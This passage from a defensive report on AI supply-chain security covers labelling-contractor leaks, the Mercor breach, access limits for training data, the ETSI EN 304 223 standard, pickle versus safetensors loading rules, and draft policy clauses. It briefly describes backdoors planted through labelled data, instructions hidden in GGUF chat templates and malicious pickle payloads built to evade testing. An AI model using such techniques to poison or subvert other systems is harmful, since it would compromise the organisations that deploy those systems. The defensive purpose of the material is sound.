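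The owner can also add a few fictional customer records with email addresses that the company monitors. A message to one of those addresses suggests that someone has copied the data. Training jobs should exclude these records so that the model doesn't learn or reveal them.

### In-house staff or labelling contractors

In-house staff can label examples on machines that the company controls, and they already know its products. Contracting firms can quickly supply hundreds of people, including specialists such as doctors and lawyers. The company then depends on the firm's hiring, software and storage, unless the firm's workers do the labeling inside the company's own environment.

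Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large labelling company, managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project material. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google.

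Anyone with a link could open the files because no login checked who the reader was. Some of the files were also editable, so a stranger without access to any client's training system could have changed the instructions that contractors followed. Restricting each document to named accounts would have prevented this, although someone would have had to update the list as contractors joined and left.

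The breach at Mercor, another supplier of training data, began with LiteLLM, an outside software library that connects applications to AI models. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor told its workers in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, that an intruder had put malware into some versions of it. This gave the intruder access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March 2026, and the intruder downloaded data.

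The customers' losses are less clear. Mercor's notice covers workers' personal information, and according to OODA Loop, reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets are unconfirmed. The news site TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen data, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The sample referred to Slack data and included videos that apparently showed Mercor's AI systems talking with its workers.

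Futurism concludes that the theft very likely exposed customers' sensitive information. The sample makes this plausible but doesn't show that the intruder took a complete training dataset. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

The check on outside software failed first. The limits on permissions and outgoing connections were also too weak, since the malware could reach systems that held personal data and the intruder could extract it. Using only checked versions of LiteLLM might have prevented the intrusion. Running it on a machine with no access to stored records would have limited the damage even if the check had missed the malware.

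A client can reduce its dependence on a contractor's security by having labelers work inside the client's environment. Labelers work through a browser, see only their current batch and can't download it. Masking can hide customers' identities, and the client keeps the logs. This setup costs more to run and may prevent contractors from using their own tools, but a breach of the contractor's storage exposes much less.

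If the data has to leave the client's systems, the client should send only the fields the task requires. The contract should require named accounts, prompt notice of a breach, and deletion of the data when the work ends. The client should also review the returned labels as it would any other proposed change to the dataset. Including examples with known answers helps catch careless or dishonest work, though a contractor who wants to plant a backdoor could label those examples correctly.

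### Why researchers want broad access

Researchers have good reasons to want more than four readers for each dataset. When a model gives a strange answer, reading similar training examples may be the quickest way to find the cause. More readers are also likely to notice more duplicates, wrong labels and suspicious records. NSA recommends regular audits of training data, and outside auditors can't properly check a company's claims about data they aren't allowed to see.

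Restrictions can also encourage people to get data in less secure ways. If permission takes a week, someone with a deadline may ask a colleague for a copy or keep one from an earlier project. The company should measure how long approvals take and treat long delays as a security problem.

Much of this work doesn't require permanent access. The company can give all researchers a masked sample of 1,000 conversations and a tool that searches the full dataset but returns only a few masked results. When investigating a fault requires the original records, the owner can grant raw access for a day, with the reason logged. Rotating the named readers every few months brings new people to the data without increasing the number who have access at once.

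Auditors can work inside the training environment and take out only their findings, after someone has checked the findings for personal or licensed text. The company shouldn't be able to remove criticism during this check. The auditors should also choose which records they see, because a sample that the company selects may leave out the worst problems.

How many people should have read access depends on the dataset. Reading collected web text usually does little harm, so the company might let every researcher read it and restrict only who can change it. For customer conversations, even four people may be too many if staff can answer most questions using masked samples. Access to evaluation questions needs to be particularly limited among the people who train the model.

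### Deleting copies when the work ends

When a project ends, the owner uses the inventory to find and delete working copies, caches, exports and the contractor's files. The company should also remove the project's read grants, service accounts and keys. Backups may keep deleted files for months, so the owner needs to know when the backups expire.

Deleting a file normally leaves its contents on the disk until new data replaces them. NSA recommends that organisations overwrite the data, use the drive's block-erase function, or destroy the encryption key before reusing or discarding a drive. Destroying the key is often the most practical choice in a rented cloud, where the customer can't reach the physical drive. It works only if every copy was encrypted with that key and nobody has kept the key elsewhere.

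The company may keep one archived copy in case the model later misbehaves and investigators need to find the examples that caused it, or because a regulator or court requires it to preserve the data. But attackers can target the archive for as long as it exists, so the company should encrypt it, give no one routine access, and set a date to reconsider whether to keep it. If the company deletes the archive, it can still keep the dataset's hash and the record of changes.

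A contractor can confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies, but the client usually can't verify this, which is another reason to keep the data inside the client's environment. Deleting the dataset doesn't remove what a model has memorised, so any checkpoint trained on the customer conversations should keep the same classification and access limits after the conversations are deleted.

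## Writing a security requirement: outcomes or file types

A company that buys an AI system usually relies on a written security requirement, such as a contract clause or a published standard that the supplier agrees to follow, because it can't watch the supplier load every model or open every dataset. An outcome requirement states the required result and leaves the method open, for example "loading a model shall not run unapproved code". A file-type requirement permits or forbids named formats, for example "do not load pickle files".

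### What the European standard requires

In December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted an AI security standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

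None of the provisions names a file format. The ones that matter most for weights and training data take several different approaches.

| Provision | What ETSI requires | Type of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-4 | Everyone who holds sensitive data, such as training data, protects it against unauthorised access | Outcome |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers put "proportionate protections" in place if training data or weights could be confidential | Outcome |
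| 5.2.2-3 | Developers create separate environments with least privilege, and keep non-public training data only in training and development environments | Prescribed measure |
| 5.2.3-2 and 5.2.3-2.1 | Anyone using a poorly documented or poorly secured model justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls | Process |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share | Prescribed technique |

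A process requirement obliges an organisation to consider a risk and record its decision, but not to achieve a particular result, so the organisation can follow every step and still load a dangerous file.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) shows how this might happen. In one example, a vendor finds a fraud-detection model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any other model but has no documentation. The vendor records its reasons for using the model, scans it for "serialization attacks", tests it and introduces it gradually on low-risk cases. The example doesn't mention a restricted loader or a safer format. A vendor could therefore follow the example and still let a pickle file run with full permissions, relying on a scanner that may miss a large share of malicious files.

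The guide's advice on outside models refers to serialisation attacks without naming pickle or safetensors. Elsewhere in the guide, ETSI names technologies as examples, including AES-256 for encrypting stored data, TLS 1.3 for data in transit and SHA-256 for hashes. Organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. Naming safetensors as an example would fit this approach.

The provision on hashes shows what can go wrong when a standard prescribes a technique. Its stated purpose is to let people verify that model components are authentic, but an attacker who can replace a file on a hub can often replace its hash too. A signature would be better evidence. ETSI's guide reduces the problem by suggesting that developers of openly available models also publish the hashes on their own website and code repository.

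### What industry asked the UK government

The ETSI standard grew out of a voluntary UK code of practice. The UK government consulted on the draft code from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question about the overall plan, 80% supported it.

Opinion was more divided on whether the code was detailed enough to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45% said it was, 32% said it wasn't and 23% didn't know. The government wrote that "a majority" had found the detail sufficient, but 45% is less than half. Even among those who answered yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail, such as sub-provisions and guidance on implementation.

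The government decided against adding sub-provisions because it didn't want the code to be prescriptive. It commissioned the company Kainos to write an implementation guide, which it then took to ETSI along with the code. It also removed fixed time periods from the provisions on staff training, and cut back detailed requirements on security testing after some respondents called them too prescriptive.

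The principle on securing the supply chain, which covers models from outside sources, had the lowest support of the twelve, at 83%. Requests for more guidance on this principle were also common. The consultation is good evidence that many organisations wanted clearer instructions, but not that they wanted those instructions to be binding. It provides little information about file formats because the government grouped the written answers into broad themes.

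The draft had recommended "cryptographic hashes or signatures". After the consultation, the UK government made the release of hashes compulsory. This made compliance easier to check, but it left out signatures, which better serve the requirement's purpose. The government also added the provision on confidential training data and weights.

### The case for stating an outcome

Regulators call an outcome requirement a performance standard and a requirement that specifies the method a prescriptive standard. The usual argument for performance standards is that they let the people doing the work choose the cheapest adequate method and adopt a better one when it appears. This argument is strong for model files because the technology changes faster than the standards do.

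Safetensors appeared in September 2022. A standard published a month earlier with a list of permitted formats would have excluded it, and anyone following that standard would have had to keep using older formats until the next revision. Revisions can be slow. The UK consultation opened in May 2024, and ETSI adopted the resulting European standard 19 months later.

PyTorch's weights-only setting shows how a named method can turn out to be unsafe after a requirement is drafted. In May 2024, "load PyTorch files with `weights_only=True`" would have been a reasonable draft requirement. In April 2025, researchers disclosed that an attacker could run code despite the setting in every version up to 2.5.1. A company using one of those versions could have kept complying with the requirement after the attack became public. Under an outcome requirement, it would have had to upgrade or find another method.

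A requirement that names only a file format also doesn't cover the program that reads the file. A company that checks only for the .safetensors extension would miss the overflow in the separate C++ loader, as well as the FlexTok flaw, which allowed code in a file's metadata to run.

A file-type rule can encourage risky behaviour. If a company bans pickle, an engineer who needs a pickle-only model has a reason to convert it quickly, perhaps on a laptop that holds cloud keys or with an online service. The conversion is the dangerous step, but the company's inspector sees only the converted file, which looks acceptable.

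Supporters of named formats can answer some of these objections. A short list in an annex is easier to revise than a whole standard, and it can include the loader and its minimum version. A rule can also cover conversion. But these additions make the requirement less of a simple file-type rule, because the list then depends on settings, versions and where the file is loaded.

### The case for naming file types

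A small company may have nobody who can judge whether a loader runs unapproved code, but it can understand "use safetensors", and a manager can check whether staff did so. By contrast, ETSI explains in its guide that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. A specialist can work with that definition, but a ten-person company can't tell from it how often to act.

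Checking formats is also quick. A company with 300 model files can run the following script on all of them in a few minutes. It reads the first nine bytes of each file because the file extension may be wrong.

```
import pathlib

def kind(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        head = f.read(9)
    if head[:4] == b"GGUF":
        return "GGUF"
    if head[:8] == b"\x89HDF\r\n\x1a\n":
        return "HDF5"
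    if head[:4] == b"PK\x03\x04":
        return "ZIP: PyTorch, Keras or something else"
    if head[8:9] == b"{":
        return "probably safetensors"
    if head[:1] == b"\x80":
        return "probably pickle"
    return "unknown"

for path in pathlib.Path("models").rglob("*"):
    if path.is_file():
        print(kind(path), "|", path)
```

The script never loads a model, so it can't trigger a malicious pickle. It finds honest mistakes, such as a renamed PyTorch checkpoint. An attacker could imitate the first bytes it checks. The script also reports the oldest kind of pickle as unknown, because that format has no distinctive first bytes. The approved loader still has to make the final check.

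Banning pickle would stop many known attacks. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle. That finding partly reflects where researchers have looked, and attackers could switch to other formats, as the people who hid instructions in GGUF chat templates did. But attackers would lose a method that takes a few lines of Python and works on any machine that loads the file without restrictions.

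Testing can't prove that a model file will never run harmful code. Suppose a pickle's payload runs only on machines with certain names, which make up 1% of all machines. The chance that 20 randomly chosen test machines all miss it is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

A careful attacker can make the condition even narrower. The same weakness affects performance standards in other industries. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The cars passed without achieving the result regulators wanted.

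Defenders of outcome requirements reply that an organisation doesn't have to rely on testing individual files. It can choose a format that cannot express instructions, examine the loader's source code, or load the file where it can do no harm. This is a good reply, but it also explains why formats matter so much. Someone has to examine each ordinary pickle file before trusting it, while examining a safetensors loader once covers every file that version reads.

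Even then, the result is evidence rather than proof. Two auditors spent a week reviewing the safetensors library and warned that they might have missed something. A company can still reasonably depend on a small, audited loader used by thousands of others, but it can't spend a week auditing each pickle file it downloads.

### Six test cases

Two simple rules show where each approach fails: "do not load pickle files" and "loading a model shall not run code that the organisation has not approved". The last column of the table gives a reasonable decision based on the risk.

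| Case | Pickle ban | "No unapproved code" | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's pickle in a disposable virtual machine with no network or credentials | Forbidden | Forbidden if the file runs any unapproved code | Allow, if only the tensors leave |
| A PyTorch checkpoint with weights-only loading | Forbidden | Allowed on a patched version | Allow on PyTorch 2.10.0 or later |
| A whole Keras model in an .h5 file with `safe_mode=True` | Allowed | Depends on the Keras version | Isolate, or load only the weights |
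| A GGUF file in a parser with a known memory flaw | Allowed | Unclear | Update the parser first |
| Safetensors weights with the author's Python files | Allowed | Forbidden until someone approves the code | Review the code or choose another model |
| A training checkpoint signed inside the company | Forbidden if it contains a pickle | Depends on what counts as approval | Allow with the restricted loader |

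The case of loading a pickle file in an isolated virtual machine shows that the outcome rule is too strict as worded. Malicious code may run inside the machine, but the machine holds nothing to steal and the operator deletes it afterwards. Both rules could therefore block the safest way to recover weights from an old file. This would be a real problem because many popular repositories offer only pickle files.

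If staff realise that the PyTorch checkpoint, a .pth file, contains a pickle, the ban prevents them from using a method that stops ordinary malicious pickles. If they don't realise this, they may load the file without any restriction and believe that they have complied. The outcome rule works better here, but only for someone who knows which PyTorch versions have the fixes.

Both rules have gaps in the Keras case. The pickle ban doesn't cover .h5 files, even in the versions of Keras that ignored `safe_mode` for them. The rule against unapproved code doesn't cover the attacks that use HDF5 to leak private files, because those attacks don't run any unapproved code.

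GGUF raises a similar problem. The Ollama leak did not involve running the attacker's code, and nobody has publicly used a GGUF file to take over a computer through llama.cpp's memory flaws. An assessor could therefore argue that an unpatched parser complies with the outcome rule until someone demonstrates such an attack. A useful rule has to cover data leaks as well as code execution.

A file-type ban offers no protection when a model combines safetensors with custom code, because the danger is in the Python files. The outcome rule applies only if "code" is defined broadly enough. The definition should include chat templates and any configuration that names a function to call. Otherwise, a supplier could comply with the wording while its loader executed text from config.json.

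A team needs the optimiser state in a signed checkpoint to resume training. A valid signature shows that the file came from the expected training job, but not that anyone approved the code in it. The restricted loader often works for optimiser state, which is mostly tensors and numbers, so the team can usually avoid choosing between trusting the signature and losing its work.

The pickle ban departs from the reasonable decision in all six cases. These cases were chosen to be difficult, so they make the ban look worse than it is. In the ordinary attack, someone loads a stranger's pickle file with full permissions on a work computer. The five-word ban would prevent this. The outcome rule would too, but only if the person loading the file understood that pickle can run code.

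### A draft clause for loading models

A clause can combine both approaches by stating a lasting outcome and referring to a separate list of accepted methods. The list gives clear instructions to people who want them, and the outcome still applies to any new format or attack the list doesn't mention. The wording below would suit a company policy or supplier contract.

> (L1) The organisation shall load models so that no file supplied with a model can make a system run unapproved code, disclose data that the load does not need, or change anything outside the load's temporary storage. (L2) L1 covers weights, configuration, tokeniser files, chat templates and scripts, and applies to conversion and inspection as well as loading. "Code" includes any text or setting that a program executes or uses to choose a function. (L3) Unapproved code may run inside a disposable environment with no network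 connection, credentials or private data. Only tensors and reviewed text may leave that environment. (L4) The organisation shall use a method on the current list, or record how another method meets L1. Someone other than the person requesting the model shall approve that record. (L5) If a flaw lets a file defeat a listed method, the organisation shall stop using that method for outside files until it has installed a fix.

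L1 forbids the HDF5 and Ollama leaks, which a rule about code alone would not cover. L2 includes inspection because some tools for examining Keras files had flaws of their own. L3 makes an exception for isolated loading so that people can recover weights from old pickle files. The exception allows only tensors and reviewed text to leave the isolated environment because a re-saved pickle could carry the attacker's code to the next machine.

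The list in force from 1 January to 30 June 2027 might look like this. Whoever issues it would first have to recheck every version number.

| Files | Accepted method | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | The reference safetensors library | Transformers later than 5.8.1 or Diffusers 0.38.0 or later, if either builds the model; someone has reviewed any custom code at a fixed commit |
| PyTorch checkpoints | PyTorch 2.10.0 or later with `weights_only=True` | Someone has reviewed every function or class added to the permitted list |
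| Keras weights in HDF5 | `load_weights` in Keras 3.12.3 on the 3.12 series, or 3.15.0 or later | The organisation's own code builds the model; the file contains no references to other files |
| GGUF | The newest build of llama.cpp, in a process without credentials | Someone has read the chat template |
| Anything else, including unrestricted pickle and whole Keras models | A disposable virtual machine that meets L3 | Only the tensors leave |

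An end date matters because an old list may be worse than none. Someone following it would have written permission to use a method that has since become unsafe. If nobody renews the list in time, L4 requires the organisation to justify each method separately, and that inconvenience encourages somebody to keep the list up to date.

L5 also applies before a CVE number exists. A CVE may appear long after the fix, as it did for the Transformers and Ollama flaws, so the team responsible for the list needs to read each listed loader's release notes. This is manageable for half a dozen programs.

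An organisation may also want a deadline for installing fixes. ETSI's guide gives the example of 48 hours for critical vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for low-risk ones. These periods are reasonable for most software, but similar flaws in model loaders, such as those in NeMo and Uni2TS, have received very different severity scores, so they could get different deadlines. L5 avoids this problem because it depends on what an attacker's file can do.

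Of the six cases, this clause would allow the isolated pickle and the weights-only checkpoint. It would forbid the unpatched GGUF parser, and it would require a virtual machine for the whole .h5 model and a code review for the safetensors model. The signed checkpoint could stay in PyTorch's format if the restricted loader accepted it. Otherwise, the team would need to record and approve a reason for trusting it.

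A small company can adopt a list from a customer, trade association or standards body and use only the methods on it, so it doesn't have to write its own list or investigate alternatives. Larger organisations with unusual needs can use the second part of L4. The main danger is that exceptions become routine, so each one should have an end date and appear in a register that the assessor can see.

### What an assessor would ask for

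A policy that repeats L1 shows only that the organisation knows the rule. The assessor also needs evidence of what happens when someone loads a model.

| Evidence | How to check it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A list of programs that load models, with their versions | Compare it with the software on several machines | A missing program, or a version older than the list permits |
| The format and hash of every model file | Run a format check and recalculate the hashes | A file that differs from its record |
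| Approvals for custom code, templates and exceptions | Choose several models and compare the approved hashes with the files in use | Files that changed after approval, or a requester who approved their own model |
| The settings of the isolated environment | Load a harmless test file that tries to contact a server the assessor controls | The server receives a connection |

As a simple additional test, the assessor gives the 27-byte "hello" pickle to each production program that loads models. A safe program rejects it. If the word "hello" appears, the program runs unrestricted pickles and fails L1. A rejection shows only that this basic attack doesn't work, so the assessor still needs to check software versions and approvals.

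The format check can cover every file, but comparing approvals takes longer. Suppose 15 of a company's 300 models have no valid approval. If the assessor checks 30 models at random, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. It makes sense to choose some models deliberately as well, starting with those that include Python files or come from unfamiliar accounts.

Assessors should also ask for records of failures and how staff dealt with them. A company that loads hundreds of outside models in a year will probably have blocked a pickle file, found a mismatched hash or had to update a library urgently. Assessors learn more from these records than from a report that lists no problems, which may mean that nobody was checking.

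### A parallel clause for training data

Requirements for data access can have the same weaknesses as file-type rules. ETSI's provision 5.2.2-3 allows non-public training data only in training and development environments. But if a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations, the originals have to stay in its help-desk system so that staff can answer customers. Read literally, the provision could forbid that, and perhaps backups too. A sensible assessor would accept both if the company protected them, but the wording leaves this to the assessor's judgment.

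A limit on the number of readers would be just as easy to check, and just as crude. An outcome requirement can adjust to each dataset:

> D1. Each person and program shall be able to read non-public training data, or change any training data, only as far as a current task requires.
>
> D2. The organisation shall be able to identify who read each non-public dataset and who changed any dataset, and to restore the last approved version.
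>
> D3. D1 and D2 apply to copies, backups and contractors' systems. A model trained on a dataset shall have the same access limits as the data until the dataset's owner approves wider access based on a test for memorised records.
>
> D4. The organisation shall use the methods on the current list, or record how another method meets D1 to D3. The dataset's owner shall approve that record.

D1 treats reading data and changing it differently because public data doesn't need to be secret but still needs protection from poisoning. D3 also covers records that a model has memorised, which a rule about storage would not cover.

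| Accepted method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Named readers with an end date for each grant | The storage system's own list of every account that can open the dataset, including administrators |
| A service account for each training job | A record that links the job to one dataset version and to the person who submitted it |
| Read-only versions that a reviewer has approved | A failed attempt to change a version, and a hash that matches the approval |
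| Logs that readers and administrators can't edit | An entry for records that the assessor has just opened |
| A separate environment for contractors | A failed attempt to download a file from a contractor's session |

The first row requires the storage system's list because written policies can be misleading. An assessor who looked only at the sensitivity ratings for data from Meta's employee-tracking programme might have been satisfied, but would have found the problem quickly by trying to open the files with an ordinary employee's account.

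Whether a task requires access is a matter of judgement, and two assessors may disagree. An assessor can make the question more concrete by asking a few people with read access what they did with the data in the past month. Someone who never opened it probably doesn't need access, and for someone who only counted records, a query tool would have been enough.

These provisions can't show that nobody has copied the data, so the assessor's report should describe the access controls and the period the logs cover, rather than claim that no data has leaked.

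### The role of ETSI TS 104 216

ETSI EN 304 223 sets the requirements, and ETSI TR 104 128 gives examples of how to meet them. The examples can help someone plan tests, but the guide does not include methods for verifying conformity. A separate technical specification, TS 104 216, covers those methods, and ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard.

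A shared assessment method is particularly important for requirements such as "proportionate protections". One assessor might accept encrypted storage, while another might also expect access logs and a list of the people allowed to read the files. If both follow the same specification, they are more likely to ask for the same evidence and reach the same result.

ETSI has used this arrangement before, in its standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, that standard also focuses on outcomes and lets manufacturers choose suitable measures. A companion specification, TS 103 701, sets out how to assess products against it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said the specification makes test results comparable. This suggests that a standard can leave methods to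 manufacturers and still give assessors a fairly detailed procedure.

However, an internet-connected camera is easier to assess in one respect, because a tester can try a list of obvious passwords and see whether the device accepts them. No equally short list covers everything a model file might do, so an assessor of AI systems has to rely more on the loader's design and version, and on the environment around it.

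EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216, the assessment specification, among its informative references, which ETSI defines as useful but not required for conformance. A supplier can therefore claim to follow EN 304 223 without having used TS 104 216. A buyer should ask who carried out any assessment, which provisions it covered and what evidence the assessor examined. A buyer who wants an assessment under TS 104 216 has to require it in the contract.

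The buyer should also check that the supplier hasn't confused TS 104 216 with TS 104 008, which has a similar purpose. TS 104 008, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), concerns repeated checks over time. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) reports that ETSI intends the specification to support compliance with the EU's AI Act, particularly for systems that change.

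Repeated checks suit model loading because a result can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. An assessor could reasonably have approved PyTorch 2.9 in December 2025, but that version stopped meeting the same requirement on 27 January 2026, when the flaw in the restricted loader became public. An assessment report should therefore give the date, the version of each loader and the list of accepted methods the assessor used. The company can then check versions and formats automatically every day and ask the assessor to return when it adds a loader, a new kind of model file or a contractor with access to its data.
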